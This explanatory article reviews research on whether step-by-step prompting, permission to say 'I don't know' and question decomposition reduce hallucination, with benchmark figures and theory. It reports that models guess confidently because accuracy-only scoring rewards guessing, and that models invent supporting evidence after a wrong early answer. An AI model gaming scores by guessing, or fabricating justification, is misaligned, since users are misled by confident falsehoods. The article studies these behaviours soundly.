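# Step-by-step prompting, permission to say "I don't know" and question decomposition as low-cost ways to reduce hallucination

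## What are the three techniques, and which errors are they meant to reduce?

A large language model is a program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer most everyday questions well, but sometimes they give a plausible answer that is false or unsupported, and state it as confidently as a true one. Researchers call this a hallucination.

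In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None replied "I don't know". One real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

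Common advice for reducing hallucination recommends three changes to the prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before its final answer, either by asking for them (zero-shot prompting) or by also including a few worked examples to imitate (few-shot prompting). A permission instruction tells the model that it may, or should, abstain (decline to answer) when it is unsure. Question decomposition splits a question into sub-questions whose answers together settle it. The three techniques mostly address different causes of wrong answers, though prompting guides often list them side by side as if they did the same job.

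### Missing facts and bad combinations

"Which city is the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?" is a multi-hop question, one that needs two or more linked facts. Here the facts are that Jørn Utzon designed the building and that he was born in Copenhagen. In this example, the model has to answer closed-book, from what it learned in training, without documents or search.

A model could hold both facts and still answer "Sydney", which appears next to the building's name in nearly all the text about it. It could also answer "Aalborg", where Utzon grew up. Either answer would be a bad combination of facts the model already had. If the question were about a village library in Jutland instead, the model would probably have no architect's name to work with, so any city it gave would be a guess. That error comes from a missing fact, which careful reasoning cannot supply.

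| Form of the prompt | Wording | Cause it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Which city is the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?" | Neither |
| Step-by-step request | The plain question, then "Think step by step before you answer." | Bad combination |
| Permission instruction | The plain question, then "If you are not sure, reply 'I don't know'." | Missing fact |
| Decomposition | "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" and then "Which city is that person's birthplace?" | Bad combination; it may also reveal which fact is missing |

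When asked to work step by step, the model writes Utzon's name before it writes a city. Each new word depends on the text so far, so the name affects which city it writes. The request adds no new facts, so for the village library the model may make up an architect and then a birthplace.

The permission instruction adds no knowledge either. It gives the model an acceptable alternative to guessing, which helps only if the model has some internal signal that separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. It does little to prevent "Aalborg" if the model is fully confident in that answer.

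Question decomposition makes the model work out one fact at a time, so the user can see which step went wrong. Either the user or the model can split the question.

The two causes are harder to separate than the table implies. Kalai and colleagues similarly distinguish errors about facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, from errors that come from a poor model. Their example of the second kind is miscounting letters, which language models are prone to because they handle text in tokens, often fragments of several letters. Book and article references are difficult to classify. Authors publicise their work, so a typical reference appears many times in training text, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The paper suggests that the model may store them badly. A user cannot distinguish a fact that appeared often in training but was not retained from one that never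 appeared, so "missing fact" has to cover both.

All three techniques are low-cost because they don't require retraining the model or connecting it to a search engine or document store, which is known as retrieval. The only direct expense is extra tokens, the units by which providers usually charge. A permission instruction adds a dozen or so. A step-by-step request adds whatever the model then writes, which can be many times the length of the answer. A split question may take several messages, each repeating some of the previous one. With a reasoning model, which is trained to write long intermediate reasoning without being asked, the user pays for the steps whether or not the prompt requests them. Apart from token charges, users lose right answers when a model abstains too readily.

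### Why models guess

When a model lacks a fact, it may produce a date or a name instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues trace this behavior to two stages of the model's development.

The earlier stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word. One might blame hallucinations on falsehoods in the training text, but the paper's argument holds even for text without a single error. It begins with an easier task than writing: looking at a statement and judging whether it is valid. The authors construct a test of this kind from a half-and-half mixture of true statements from the training distribution and errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can double as the judge. It assigns a probability to every statement, so one can count a statement as "valid" whenever that probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. The paper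 then proves that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of statements it misjudges in the is-it-valid test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. δ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model and the training distribution differ in the total probability they give to the statements above the cut-off.

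Both subtracted terms tend to be small, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and the usual training objective pushes δ towards zero. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will misjudge about half the test, so the bound on its rate of false birthdays is near 100%.

The paper's second result covers real training text, which mixes famous facts with obscure ones. For arbitrary facts, the pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

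The trouble probably lies with facts never seen, and the share of facts seen once helps estimate how often those will come up. Alan Turing devised the estimator. When a large share of a sample consists of things that appeared only once, a similar share of what comes next will be things that have not appeared before. For example, if many birthdays each appear in only one obituary, that suggests many others appear in none.

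This theorem describes a simplified world in which every fact is random, independent of the others and expressible in only one way. It applies to pretrained models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. It does not show that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same argument, calls it a common misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.) Permission to say "I don't know" is meant to encourage a model to abstain in such cases.

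Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but they often don't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are scored. Most tests of language models report accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly, and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point it would not get by abstaining, so a model that guesses scores higher over thousands of questions. Of ten influential evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench offered even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers choose their data, methods and final models partly by such scores.

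The paper shows that accuracy scoring favours a model that guesses. The claim that public scoreboards cause the guessing in finished models is more of an inference, because the paper's experiments prompt existing models and do not train any under different scoring rules. Its figures for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how accuracy can conflict with avoiding false statements. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. An accuracy table ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many false statements. The paper's proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself.

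### Counting wrong answers and missing ones

Comparing models that can abstain requires more than one measure. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining. The false-answer rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Over-abstention means abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly.

A hypothetical model gets 60 of 100 questions right when it has to answer all of them. The table shows five ways it might behave. All the numbers are invented.

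| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Coverage | False-answer rate | Over-abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| Abstains when in real doubt | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70% | 21% | 5 |
| Answers only the easiest questions | 18 | 2 | 80 | 20% | 10% | 42 |
| Abstains on a random half | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 40% | 30 |
| Reasons better, answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 25% | 0 |

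A model can minimise its false-answer rate by answering only the easiest questions. The rate falls from 40% to 10% here only because the model answers fewer questions. It gains no right answers and withholds 42 that it could have given. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the use. It may well be for drug doses, but it makes no sense for a pub quiz.

Random abstention halves the number of wrong answers, from 40 to 20, but leaves the false-answer rate unchanged. An experiment that reports only "50% fewer hallucinations" could therefore describe a model that abstains at random half the time. Better reasoning lowers the false-answer rate to 25%, close to the 21% for well-judged abstention, and produces 20 more right answers than that abstention does. A claim that a prompt "reduces hallucination" therefore needs at least two numbers, one for wrong answers and one for right answers or coverage.

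GPT-5-mini answered 37% of SimpleQA questions (its coverage) and got 57% of those answers wrong (its false-answer rate), against 97% and 79% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it that wrong answers carried no penalty and it should guess, it almost stopped abstaining. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. By that measure, over-abstention affected about 6 questions in 100, and some of those extra right answers must have been lucky guesses.

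### Rates in late 2026

The best current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) described the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A revision in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

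The company's "hallucination rate" differs from the false-answer rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. On the invented figures above, the model that answers everything has a hallucination rate of 100%, as does the better reasoner with 75 right answers. The model that answers only the easiest questions has a rate of 2%.

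A model can have a very low hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, while knowing very little, as long as it abstains. This helps explain the company's leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 67. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which makes its false-answer rate about 13% and its hallucination rate a little over half. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, 4%, so they answer no more than about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8%. An even smaller one, MiniCPM5-1B, once led the table with 1% on the older question set.

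A year earlier, the order among the large developers was nearly the reverse. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and even the leading models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released soon afterwards, had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Since then, Google's rates have fallen sharply, while some of Anthropic's have risen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5's rate rose 14 points to 50% because the model answered more often when uncertain.

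Claude Fable 5.1 followed the same pattern. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. Comparisons across the whole year are rough because the question set changed, but the swing from 88% to 4% is too large for that change to explain easily.

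These differences are also a reason not to rely too heavily on the scoring explanation, because the big developers all face much the same public scoreboards, yet their models abstain at very different rates. Some of the scoreboards are also changing. Artificial Analysis's composite index now gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, so a guess can lose a model points.

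The research institute Epoch AI instead asks models to guess when it runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question factual test that Google developed from SimpleQA. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Because these rates differ so much, accuracy scores partly measure willingness to guess. In August 2026 Epoch AI therefore began adding a short instruction that calls the exercise "a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. It chose this wording after trying nine candidates on 12 models. Across the models it re-tested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

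## Why does writing out steps improve reasoning, and by how much?

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best known of the three techniques. Most of the evidence for it comes from mathematics problems, where the question contains every fact needed to answer it. That evidence is therefore about errors in combining facts, and has little bearing on errors caused by missing facts.

### The original results

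In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions in the prompt before the real question. Ordinary few-shot prompting gives example questions with only their final answers. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after ordinary examples, but after worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

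"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports that writing out steps raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that was the hardest test in the study. PaLM was the largest model tested, with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Small models gained nothing. The researchers also read 50 of the solutions in which another Google model, LaMDA 137B, reached the right answer. The reasoning was correct in 48 of them, and in the other two the model reached the answer by chance.

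Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that one sentence could provide much of the benefit of worked examples, which take effort to write. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with its reasoning. A second prompt then repeated the question and the reasoning, and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number. They used the second prompt because free-form reasoning may mention many numbers, and a program that marks the answers has to identify the final one.

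Self-consistency builds on either method. A model normally writes one chain of reasoning, choosing the most probable token each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, added some randomness to the choice of tokens, drew 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that correct chains would agree, while faulty ones would tend to go wrong in different ways. If most chains share a mistake, the method returns the wrong answer. It also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and uses about 40 times as many output tokens as a single chain.

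| Technique | Compared with | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Examples with bare answers | 17.9% → 56.9% | 33.8% → 93.0% (GPT-3) |
| "Let's think step by step" | The plain question | 12.5% → 43.0% | 25.5% → 66.1% |
| Self-consistency with worked examples | One chain with worked examples | 56.5% → 74.4% | 94.7% → 99.3% |

MultiArith is another set of multi-step word problems. All the figures are for PaLM 540B, except one pair that Kojima and colleagues measured on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

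Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the chain behind it, adjusted for length. That gave 74.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as a simple majority vote. The model gave its good and bad chains similar probabilities, so agreement between chains was more informative than the probability of any one of them.

These numbers are now out of date. Another GPT-3 variant had already reached 100% on MultiArith in 2022 using self-consistency. By 2024, leading models answered roughly 95% of GSM8K correctly, which leaves very little for a prompt to improve.

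### How a written step helps

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each, drops 9 rolls and packs the rest into bags of 5. How many bags does the baker fill? The answer is 15, and finding it takes three operations, each of which after the first uses the result of the one before.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed stack of layers. To produce one token, the model passes the text so far through the stack once. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but it can only use results from earlier layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations that depend on one another the model can do in one pass. A longer question gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers.

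To answer "15" immediately, the model has to get from 84 to 75 to 15 inside a single pass. If it writes the steps, the work looks like this:

| Latest text | Operation still to do | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 6 × 14 | 84 |
| "6 × 14 = 84" | 84 − 9 | 75 |
| "84 − 9 = 75" | 75 ÷ 5 | 15 |

Once the model has written "84", the next pass has that number in its input, so no pass has to do more than one of the operations. For the same reason, if the model writes 82 in the first row, every later row will probably be wrong too.

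Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a formal version of this intuition for arithmetic expressions with brackets. They showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can't always give the answer directly once expressions are long enough, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the expression's length. The proof assumes that two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as nearly all complexity theorists believe. Roughly speaking, circuits of fixed depth can solve the problems in TC⁰, while problems in NC¹ may need circuits that get deeper as the input grows. But a transformer with just five layers can evaluate expressions of any length if it rewrites the expression after each operation, because each written step in effect adds depth.

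They also trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, systems of equations and two standard programming problems, with a million examples in each training set. Three-layer networks that learned to write the steps were almost perfect, while networks trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a more general result. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, if it writes out about T steps. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the one or two earlier outputs it needs. In one of their experiments, the network had to work out the combined effect of a long series of reshufflings of five items. Without steps,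 its accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one item out of five. With steps, even shallow networks could learn the task.

The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds very little to what a transformer can compute. With a number proportional to the length itself, the network can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. For an input of 1,000 tokens, these are roughly 10 and 1,000 steps. A sentence or two of reasoning may therefore not help with a long problem.

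This account explains the results of two of the control experiments by Wei and colleagues. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation it needed. The dots gave it extra tokens but no intermediate results, and it did no better than with an ordinary prompt. In the other, the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, which didn't help either. If steps worked only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, examples with the reasoning after the answer might have helped too.

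However, the theorems concern networks with ideal settings and inputs that can grow without limit. PaLM 540B has 118 layers, and a GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps, so it seems unlikely that the model failed most of these problems because it ran out of layers. More probably, it had seen a lot of worked arithmetic in its training text but had never learned to do several operations in one pass without writing them out.

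### Joining facts that rarely appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) explain the benefit by the training text rather than the network's design. A document usually covers a few closely related things. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but text about France seldom describes the climate of its capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital will probably do better if it writes "Paris" first, because it has often seen France linked to Paris and Paris linked to its climate.

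The same applies to the birthplace of the Sydney Opera House's architect. Write A for the building, B for the architect and C for the birthplace. If the building tells you nothing more about the birthplace once you know the architect, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

The sum runs over the possible architects. A model that has rarely seen A and C together estimates the left side badly, but it may know both factors on the right quite well. A proof for a simplified case shows that going through the intermediate facts gives a less biased estimate. In the proof, a model that has never seen two variables together treats every value of the second as equally likely. The real networks trained in the same study tended instead to fall back on whichever value was most common overall.

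To test the idea, researchers generated artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. They trained a small language model on a million samples from each world, never putting both members of 25 strongly related pairs of variables in the same sample. They asked the model to predict one member of a pair from the other. Filling in intermediate variables first made the predictions more accurate, but only if the training samples contained small neighbourhoods of related variables. The model did about as well when it chose the intermediate variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

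This is the theory that applies most directly to factual questions, but it requires the model to have learned each link. For the village library in Jutland, the model's estimate of P(B | A) is itself a guess.

*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that asking for steps merely constrains the model to imitate the form of reasoning in its training text. On this view, step-by-step prompting should work on familiar kinds of problem, and the model should imitate bad reasoning as readily as good. As some support for this, Li and colleagues cite evidence that worked examples improve accuracy even when the reasoning in them is wrong. But the argument is theoretical, and it is compatible with the other accounts, because a model that imitates worked arithmetic still writes down intermediate results, such as "84", that a later pass can use.

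A recent experiment suggests that models can get the benefit of step-by-step reasoning without writing out long chains. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared direct and step-by-step prompts on 25 tasks. Step-by-step prompts raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and from 52% to 77% on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. When the researchers instead used the direct prompt and adjusted the model's internal state once, just before it began its answer, accuracy rose to 85% and 86%, with about a tenth of the tokens. They built each adjustment from the model's internal states as it reasoned about the same question, sorted by whether copying a state into the direct prompt produced the right answer. This method can't replace prompting because it requires knowing the answer, but it suggests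 that the models could do more than their direct answers showed.

### Which tasks gain

By 2024, "think step by step" had become standard advice for almost any question. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether published results supported this advice. They searched all 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total.

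| Type of task | Average gain from steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning, such as sorting words or tracking objects | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All other types together | 0.7 |

Even the 0.7 points may overstate how much the technique helps. The authors note that a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, and that a fair comparison would give the direct method the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

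Because published comparisons may be a biased sample, the researchers also ran their own, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, while questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension gained little or nothing. There was no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, which suggests that the phrase alone may not fix the Opera House question. Results were better on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions also need several facts, with 10 of the 14 models improving significantly.

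The researchers found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from law to physics, as much as 95% of the total gain from writing out steps came from cases in which the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This is a crude way to sort questions, and it depends partly on what the model wrote, but such a lopsided split would be unlikely if steps helped with exam questions in general.

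The researchers then tested which part of the work benefits from written steps. Solving a word problem involves planning (turning the words into equations) and execution (working the equations out). They had models write their plan as a short computer program and compared three ways of finishing: the model gave the answer straight from the program, worked through the program step by step, or handed it to a computer to run. For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Working through the program step by step helped much more, and running it on a computer usually beat both. So the written steps help mostly with execution, which a computer does faster and usually more reliably. This fits the theory well, since each result in execution depends on the previous one.

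Sprague and colleagues worried that some models had seen GSM8K's questions in training, so they added a version with larger numbers. They tested prompts rather than reasoning models, whose results fit the pattern less well. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5 answered 20.1% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 41.4% with its normal reasoning, though the questions involve hardly any arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.9 points on the same test, so the effect varies a lot between models.

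### Tasks that steps make worse

An average gain near zero can hide losses on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for such losses by adapting six tasks from psychology on which people sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. For example, witnesses who describe a face can become worse at recognising it. On three of the six tasks, writing out steps consistently made language models perform worse.

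In one test, the model was given 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first; guessing would score 50%. Most of the other models scored 2 to 9 points lower when they reasoned first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 36.3 points, is harder to interpret because it compares o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with a different model, GPT-4o, answering directly.

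Another task was to pick out a photograph of the same person from five similar faces. All six models scored lower when they wrote out steps, although for one of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third task shows most clearly what goes wrong. The model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group correctly for eight of the ten. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate, so a model could memorise the answers. GPT-4o learned the whole list in 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly. When it wrote out steps, it needed 12.5, and often hadn't finished when the researchers stopped at 15. It got stuck at eight out of ten, presumably because it kept reasoning towards the general rule and overlooking the exceptions. A strongly worded instruction to match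 the licence plates removed the problem.

The other three tasks gave mixed results. GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% at spotting contradictions in one dataset, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Writing out steps made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water, and mostly helped models choose the best apartment from a long list of features. People do badly at choosing the apartment when they deliberate, probably because they can't hold all the features in mind, whereas a model has the whole list in its prompt.

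Liu and colleagues picked these tasks because they expected losses. To see how unusual the losses were, they drew 100,000 random samples from 378 of the comparisons by Sprague and colleagues. No sample had as large an average drop as the six tasks. Large losses therefore do occur but are uncommon, at least on the benchmarks researchers normally use.

The hidden-rules task also complicates the claim that steps help with symbolic problems, because its rules are as formal as any in mathematics. The difference may be that the model has to discover the rules. When it multiplies 6 by 14, it already knows the procedure. With the letter strings, it has to state a rule from only 15 examples, and it then relies on the poor rule it wrote.

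Results for newer models are also mixed. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compared direct and step-by-step answers to questions about images, and found that steps made little difference or did harm on perception tasks, as with the faces. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped models understand what a speaker meant in a social situation. It hurt on some trick questions and simple physics, where models sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. When given one example to follow, Qwen3.6-27B did worse with its reasoning mode on, and for Gemma4-31B the mode made almost no difference on four tasks. These tasks are also symbolic, but the models could already do most of them nearly perfectly, so reasoning had little room to improve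 the results and more room to worsen them.

### When more steps stop helping

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. Longer reasoning is therefore not always better, even if written steps add computing power.

One explanation for errors in long chains of reasoning is that each step adds another chance of a mistake. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects itself, a chain of 10 steps is free of errors 82% of the time, and a chain of 50 only 36%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with an account of this kind, in which the best chain length also shrinks as models become more capable. The paper itself attributes the errors to the limited capacity of the model's attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier parts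 of the text.

A drop in accuracy as reasoning gets longer is also hard to interpret, because hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. Experiments that limit the length are more convincing. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures on questions about what other people know or believe. Capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, so at least some of the harm there seems to come from the length itself.

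### What counts as a direct answer

Each gain in this section is the difference between a model's scores with and without written steps, and the score without steps depends on how researchers prompt the model to answer directly. In one set of results from Kojima and colleagues, which used an answer prompt tailored to the question's format, adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's accuracy on StrategyQA from 12.7% to 54.8%. With the plain answer prompt "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them, so the apparent gain of 42 points came from the wording of the direct prompt.

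The more common problem today is that models reason when nobody has asked them to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) describes the same behavior in six models with their reasoning mode switched off. It was least common on yes-or-no questions and most common on open-ended ones.

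The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting can depend heavily on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested 36 models, and the most accurate one gained only 2.7 points compared with when it was asked to answer directly. Compared with when it was forced to answer at once, it gained 16.0 points, so most of the benefit of reasoning was already present in the supposedly direct answers. Switching baselines also changed which of two models gained more in about one in five pairs.

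Sprague and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the answer came early in the direct responses, so their main pattern probably holds. But a small gain on a recent model could mean either that steps don't help with the task or that the model was already writing them when asked for a direct answer. The makers of flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off, so researchers have to construct a direct answer artificially for those models, and the gain they report will depend on how they do it.

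## Does step-by-step reasoning reduce invented facts?

Questions about people or books, unlike most mathematics problems, depend on facts the model learned in training. Models that reason before answering such questions usually get somewhat more of them right, but they also get some wrong that they would have answered correctly without reasoning. Some experiments suggest that training a model to reason also makes it less likely to say "I don't know" when it should.

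### Answers that come before their reasons

A model that starts its reply with a wrong "Yes" or "No" may then make up evidence to match, because everything it writes afterwards depends partly on that word. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and then gave a false factorisation, 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered that it is not.

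GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, each answered three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. Another asked whether a US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the answer was always no. The last set listed 12 one-way flights between 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. The table shows how often they were wrong, with and without "Let's think step by step".

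| Questions | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, with steps | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |
| Average | 60.1% | 9.4% | 83.4% | 3.9% |

In new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had made in support of its wrong direct answers, and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so most of these claims didn't come from missing knowledge. For example, GPT-4 wrote that John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but it correctly named Bowdoin when the researchers asked only about his college. Reasoning first lets a model retrieve such facts before it answers, which is probably why neither model made a mistake on the senator questions once it wrote out steps.

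But the test may exaggerate the benefit. All the questions in each set had the same right answer, so a model with a habit of answering "Yes" to questions about senators would get nearly all of them wrong. GPT-4's error rate of 87% is far above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests such a habit, and the new prompt may have helped partly by breaking it. The follow-up questions have a similar weakness, because the claims were all false and a tendency to answer "No" would look like recognizing the errors. Both models are also long out of date.

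Step-by-step reasoning didn't eliminate snowballing. In one answer about flights, ChatGPT's third step listed three flights out of city E when there were only two, and its fourth step used the one that didn't exist. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining mistakes, 55 involved a claim that GPT-4 rejected when the researchers asked about it separately. Writing out steps delays the final answer, but a model can build on a wrong early step just as it can build on a wrong early answer.

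### The same model with and without thinking

Some newer models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison because the model is identical in both modes. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two modes in five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. With thinking off, the prompt supplies an empty reasoning section, so the model goes straight to its answer.

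The questions came from TriviaQA, a large quiz dataset. The researchers counted how many answers changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, when they turned thinking on. The figures below are shares of all questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
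| 4 billion | 39.8% | 46.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 62.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Thinking helped on balance at every model size, by about 4 to 7 points. But with thinking, the 8-billion-parameter model missed about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without it. Even for the largest model, the figure was one in ten. Wang and colleagues call these errors thinking-induced hallucination.

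The reasoning behind the lost answers often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" and "but I'm getting confused". The researchers argue that when a model is unsure of a fact, more thinking adds no evidence and may introduce a wrong name or an unsupported association. For instance, a model that would have answered "Copenhagen" to the Opera House question might recall that Utzon grew up in Aalborg and switch to that answer.

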